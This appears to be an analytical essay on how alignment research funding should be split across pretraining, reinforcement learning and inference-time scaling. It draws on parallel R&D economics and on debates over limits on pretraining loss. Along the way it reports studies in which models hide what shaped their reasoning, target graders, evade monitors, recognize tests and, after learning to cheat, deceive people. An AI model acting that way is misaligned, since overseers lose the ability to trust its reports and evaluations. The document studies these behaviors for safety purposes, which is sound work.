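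Written reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The o3 checkpoints in Højmark's study took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs on tests designed to detect this, but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading, and its internal monitor found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of them.

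A model that deliberately hides its plans would be harder to catch than one that leaves things out. In August 2025 METR found that models from several companies struggled to evade monitors, but two months later it reported that small models could learn to evade larger ones. In April 2026 METR tested how well four reasoning models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. They succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, which rose to 8.8% after a little training on other tasks of this kind. Models still had poor control over their written reasoning, but a developer could improve it by accident while training them to follow instructions in general.

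The amount of text also makes monitoring difficult. A 100,000-token chain of reasoning is about 75,000 words and would take a person about five hours to read, so AI systems have to do most of the monitoring. If the monitor has a tenth as many active parameters as the model it watches, reading everything adds only about 10% to the computation.

False alarms are harder to deal with. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves serious misbehavior. If the monitor catches 95% of these runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 10,100 alarms in a million runs, and only 95 would be real.

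### Capability that depends on the budget

When part of a model's ability comes from computation at answering time, what the model can do varies with how much computation it is given. In a 2025 essay on AI governance, Toby Ord argued that access to the most advanced abilities would then depend on who can pay for the computation. A large company or a government could get results that an ordinary subscriber using the same model never sees.

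This affects safety tests directly. Suppose each attempt at a dangerous task costs $10 and succeeds once in a thousand tries. A tester who spends $1,000 on 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who spends $10,000 on 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance. Testers therefore need to report their budget with each result. The result also goes out of date as prices fall, because more people can then afford 1,000 attempts.

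Expensive inference helps defenders in one respect, because someone who steals a model, or a small group that downloads one, still needs a lot of hardware to get the best results from it.

Rules based on training computation fit this situation poorly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of $10^{26}$, and counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward it. Neither law counts the computation used to answer users. If the tradeoff Jones found for the game of Hex held for these models, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's computation could match one trained at the threshold by using 15 times as much computation per answer. Nobody knows the actual rate for language models in general.

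More efficient training causes the same problem. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would apparently fall below California's threshold, including some that were the most capable of their time. Training computation is still useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it works better as one of several triggers for closer examination than as a measure of danger.

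Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss has a similar weakness. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but less good than other ways of slowing AI development. They also think it would be easy to game. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so predicts ordinary text badly. Kaplan agrees that companies could raise their models' measured loss while keeping almost all of their ability.

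A broader rule would limit all the computation a company spends on making its AI more capable, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but someone would have to define what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and product work, and to count an activity as capability work when in doubt. Kaplan would instead use other measurements alongside pretraining loss. According to 凤凰网, these are the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

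### Methods that apply to every way of scaling

Behavioral evaluation means giving a model tasks and observing what it does. It works on any model, however the developer made it, but it becomes less reliable if the model can recognize a test. In November 2026, METR had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

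Reward-seeking makes the problem worse, because a model that tries to please graders will also try to please evaluators. Højmark and colleagues saw this in tests of reward-seeking itself, where some models reasoned that they should side with the user because the graders would reward that. Researchers can make tests more realistic or, as in the o3 experiment, change what the model has learned outside the test.

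Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, so it does not depend on what the model writes or on whether it recognizes a test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The differences in activations revealed the subject, even when the models were reading unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training largely removed these traces, so the method may work less well on commercial models, whose training is much broader.

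Anthropic has used similar tools on a commercial model, Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from other environments, and that this difference grew during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Because the researchers changed the representation directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But interpretability tools still reveal only some of what a model computes, and researchers usually have to rebuild them for each new model.

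The table classifies a method as regime-specific if its value depends on one way of scaling AI staying important, and as regime-independent if it would keep its value even if companies changed how they scale AI.

| Method | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from training text | Regime-specific (pretraining) | Works while models get the knowledge from pretraining; search tools can supply it later |
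| Adding text about well-behaved AI | Regime-specific (pretraining) | Changes the starting point for later training; nobody knows how much heavy reinforcement learning would undo |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Regime-specific (pretraining) | Miss gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers |
| Finding and repairing flawed graders | Regime-specific (reinforcement learning) | Matters in proportion to how much behavior the rewards shape |
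| Inoculation prompting | Regime-specific (reinforcement learning) | Changes what a model learns from exploiting a reward |
| Measuring and modeling reward-seeking | Regime-specific (reinforcement learning) | Addresses a tendency that training against a grader is thought to cause |
| Reading written reasoning | Regime-specific (inference) | Needs models that reason at length in readable language |
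| Testing ability at several spending levels | Regime-specific (inference) | Matters most when extra computation changes the result a great deal |
| Monitoring and restricting an agent's actions | Regime-independent | Applies to what a system does, whatever produced its abilities |
| Behavioral evaluation | Regime-independent | Works on any finished model, but needs tests that the model does not recognize |
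| Interpretability | Regime-independent | Every neural network has activations to study, though the tools need rebuilding for new models |

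## How should alignment research divide its effort among the three?

Nobody can reliably predict which way of scaling will matter most in a few years, so alignment researchers have to spread their effort. A sensible plan is to put the largest share into methods that work regardless of which one dominates, divide most of the rest according to how important each way of scaling seems, and keep at least a small team on each.

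### Paying for several attempts at once

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson argued that funding rival designs at the same time can be cheaper than picking one. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes his example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

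With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is $0.6^2$, or 36%. The expected cost in millions of dollars is

$$20 + 0.64 \times 50 + 0.36 \times 100 = 88$$

which is 2 less than with one prototype, so the second one more than pays for itself. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the project takes.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|
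| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Nelson concluded that the air force should build three prototypes at once. Scherer added the last row of the table. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest of these strategies if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars, because the air force can stop as soon as it has a good design.

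Nelson's 1959 memo *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's summary of the memo adds that early work should be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. Alignment research meets the first two conditions. It often meets the others too, since testing a method on a small open model costs far less than building it into the training of a leading one.

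The atomic bomb is probably the most famous case. In 1942 US authorities supported five methods of producing the nuclear material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and carried four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, according to Scherer. Centrifuges were one of the favorites in December 1941 but proved intractable, and the authorities canceled the plant less than a year later.

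Chipmakers also hedged in lithography. IBM funded X-ray lithography, and in 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company that put about $250 million into extreme ultraviolet lithography. Yet the next method to succeed was immersion lithography, which the 2001 roadmap slides had not listed. Spreading money across the known candidates does not protect against one that nobody has listed.

### An example with invented numbers

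Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that reinforcement learning will matter most, a 30% chance that pretraining will and a 20% chance that inference will. Only research on the one that matters most will turn out to be useful. Its value grows with the square root of its funding, so four times the money buys twice the value. If the three lines of research receive shares $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ of the budget, the expected value is

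$$V = 0.5\sqrt{x_1} + 0.3\sqrt{x_2} + 0.2\sqrt{x_3}$$

where 1 would mean that the funder had put everything on the right line.

At the best split, an extra dollar adds the same value wherever it goes. For a line with chance $p$ and share $x$, this value is proportional to $p/\sqrt{x}$, so the shares must be proportional to the squares of the chances. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11% of the budget. The last column of the table shows what happens if the funder has reinforcement learning and inference the wrong way round.

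| Split | Value if the chances are right | Value if they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 66%, 24%, 11% | 0.616 | 0.470 |
| Equal | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| All on reinforcement learning | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The equal split beats the tuned one if the probability of such a reversal exceeds about 27%. But a funder who considers a reversal that likely can do better than either split by adjusting the estimates to account for it. The chances then become 42%, 30% and 28%, the best split becomes 51%, 26% and 23%, and the expected value is 0.587. Doubt should therefore move the split toward equality, but usually not all the way.

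The square root is an assumption too, and no one has measured how the value of alignment research grows with funding. If value grew with the fourth root, so that extra money helped even less, the best share for reinforcement learning would fall to 56%. If value grew with the three-quarters power, the share would rise to 87%.

### When all three matter at once

Leading developers already use all three ways of scaling, so suppose that 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the shares of the total risk that come from each way. The formula and the best split stay the same, but the tuned split now yields 0.616 for certain, whereas before it would have yielded 0.81, 0.49 or 0.32 depending on which line mattered.

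The answer does change if failing to solve any one of the three problems is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the chance of solving each problem equals the square root of its share of the budget. With an equal split, each problem has a 58% chance of being solved, and the chance of solving all three is 19%. With the tuned split, the individual chances are 81%, 49% and 32%, and the chance of solving all three is only 13%.

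Real risks probably lie somewhere between these cases. A good monitor can catch some of the harm from a flawed grader, so one failure isn't always fatal. But a model that has learned to cheat is much more dangerous if nobody can read its reasoning.

Including regime-independent work changes the best split more than any of this. If a fourth line is certain to be useful but worth only half as much, for the same money, as the right regime-specific line, the best split gives it 40%, reinforcement learning 40%, pretraining 14% and inference 6%. If the chances are reversed, the loss is now 14% of the value, compared with 24% without the fourth line. If the fourth line is worth 80% as much, its share rises to 63%. But regime-independent work such as evaluation and interpretability might be worth much less than assumed here, because models can recognize tests and interpretability tools reveal only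 part of what a model computes.

### What to fund now and what to keep alive

Projects that take years should mostly be regime-independent, and regime-specific ones should aim to produce something usable within months, because a shift in how AI scales is more likely during a longer project. AI progress has shifted between ways of scaling twice since the start of 2024. If shifts arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one during a project of $t$ years is $1 - e^{-t/2}$, which is 12% for three months, 39% for a year and 78% for three years. Two shifts are a tiny sample, but the recommendation is fairly safe even if the rate is off by half.

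Among the regime-specific methods, work on reinforcement learning has the strongest case for funding now. Companies use reinforcement learning heavily, flawed graders already cause problems, and fixing them helps immediately. Work on written reasoning is also urgent because developers could accidentally lose readable reasoning and might not get it back.

For pretraining, the most useful next step is probably an experiment, because nobody has shown that the benefit of adding stories about well-behaved AI survives heavy reinforcement learning. Like Nelson's prototype, a test on an open model would be cheap and would show whether a much larger effort makes sense.

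Other lines of research deserve a small team even though they may never prove useful. One is developing ways to monitor models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would become essential if developers adopted such designs. Under the square-root rule, a line with 5% of the budget produces 22% of what it would with the full budget. A small team also keeps people and tools together, so it can grow quickly.

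For long-shot ideas, it's usually best to start with a few projects and add more over time. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, because an early success makes later projects unnecessary. Modest changes to this schedule add little to the cost.

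Funders should also reserve some funding for ideas that nobody has proposed yet. Under the square-root rule, reserving 10% lowers the value of the rest by only about 5%.

### When to move people and money

Three indicators would help show when the balance is changing.

| Indicator | What to look for | Where to move effort |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per unit of computation | New base models reach a lower loss than older ones did with the same computation | Pretraining |
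| Share of computation by stage | One stage takes a growing share of the total | That stage |
| Capability gained without a fall in loss | Scores rise clearly while loss stays flat | Reinforcement learning and inference |

The first would have given an early warning in 2026. The February and April releases each lowered OpenAI's loss by more than any release since GPT-4 except GPT-4.5, so the company's staff could have noticed the recovery by April. Outsiders didn't see the numbers until November, and they didn't see the computation behind them.

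How a company divides its computation among the stages could be the earliest signal of a shift, because the company has to commit hardware before it has a model to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its computation, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Alignment funders would need the computation figures broken down into pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Even then, better methods can make a stage more important without changing its share.

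Capability at a given loss is the easiest of the three for outsiders to follow, but it is noisy. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gain of two or three points between two models means little. The problem may be getting worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The indicator also doesn't separate reinforcement learning from inference unless testers fix the number of tokens a model may use.

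Funders can ignore small changes in all of these. In the three-line example, if the chance for reinforcement learning rises from 50% to 60% and the others shrink in proportion, the best share for it rises from 66% to 81%. But a funder who keeps the old split loses only about 1.5% of the value, and reorganizing teams could easily lose more than that. Ignoring a complete reversal, however, would lose 24%. For changes in between, it makes sense to redirect new hires and grants first and leave existing projects alone.

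### Limits on pretraining loss

The debate over loss-based limits in late 2026 shows what can go wrong when a plan relies on one measure. Pachocki wants developers to pass each limit only after they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to monitoring written reasoning. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, so loss could serve as a common yardstick no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss approaches 0.70.

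Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

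A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training computation because it also covers progress from more efficient methods. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz made this point.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the only limit, because such a limit would miss later gains, be easy to game and push companies toward reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) supports the last objection with an Anthropic study from November 2025. In that study, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations they had not trained on. This shows the harm bad rewards can do, but not that a loss limit would make companies choose worse rewards.

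If the ratio in Ivanov's figures for open models also held at the leading companies, freezing loss would cut the pace of progress by only about half, and by less if companies moved the spare computation into reinforcement learning.

Research into better pretraining would also continue under the limit, and Lorica notes that labs could use the time to find better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warned that the slowdown could end suddenly if another country stole the accumulated progress. Patel and Han's small models imply an efficiency gain of 1.9 times a year, which would compound to about 3.6 times over two years under the limit.

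Comparing models across companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy. The companies would still need a shared test text that neither had trained on.

Westover and Sheffield set out three requirements for a measure that limits AI companies' computation, which are also useful for judging a loss limit. The measure should substantially slow progress, it should keep working when companies try to get around it, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. A loss limit might meet the first and third requirements, but it does badly on the second. Their own proposal, a limit on computation for capability work, would also let companies spend the remaining computation on safety. That could expand the budget for alignment research,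 whereas a loss limit frees computation that companies may spend on reinforcement learning.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. According to 凤凰网, he thinks such limits could work alongside a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under it, a company would wait for a period after training a new model before using models that could advance the frontier to develop stronger AI.

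If labs adopt a limit on loss, alignment funders should treat it as a fourth indicator. The limit would give labs a reason to expand reinforcement learning, so research on graders and reward-seeking should grow before the new models appear.

### Reasons to hedge less

*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplicated research, but competing firms duplicate too much. Alignment groups compete for grants and recognition, so they could also duplicate too much work if each one hedges separately and they all choose the same safe projects.

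Specialized skill is a more serious problem. Someone who knows how to filter training text may need many months to become good at interpretability, and a new team produces little at first. In the three-line example, suppose each line has a fixed start-up cost before it produces anything. If that cost exceeds about 9% of the budget, the funder does best to drop the least likely line. Above about 21%, only one line is worth funding. A small organization should therefore usually specialize. For the whole field, the start-up cost is a much smaller share of the budget, so hedging still makes sense.

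The forecasters led by Lifland now think AI will probably outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If so, a three-year project would be too late, whichever way of scaling it concerned. With only a year left, today's training methods would also be a better guide to the ones that will matter. But Nelson's calculation shows that trying several approaches at once is more useful when delays are expensive, and faster AI research could bring the next transition sooner. A short deadline is therefore a better reason to drop slow projects than to concentrate on one way of scaling.

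Some of the work requires access that only the labs have. Outsiders can't repair a company's private graders or compare checkpoints it hasn't released. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, could publish only part of what it learned. It was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. METR found that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not have settled every question. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, which should narrow the gap in access.

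Until then, outside funders should take the labs' work into account when they divide their own money. Suppose the best split for the whole field is the example's 66% for reinforcement learning, 24% for pretraining and 11% for inference, and the labs control 60% of the total and spend all of it on reinforcement learning. To reach that split, outsiders would put about 15% of their own budget into reinforcement learning, 59% into pretraining and 26% into inference. They can do much of the pretraining work on small open models, as O'Brien's and Tice's groups did.
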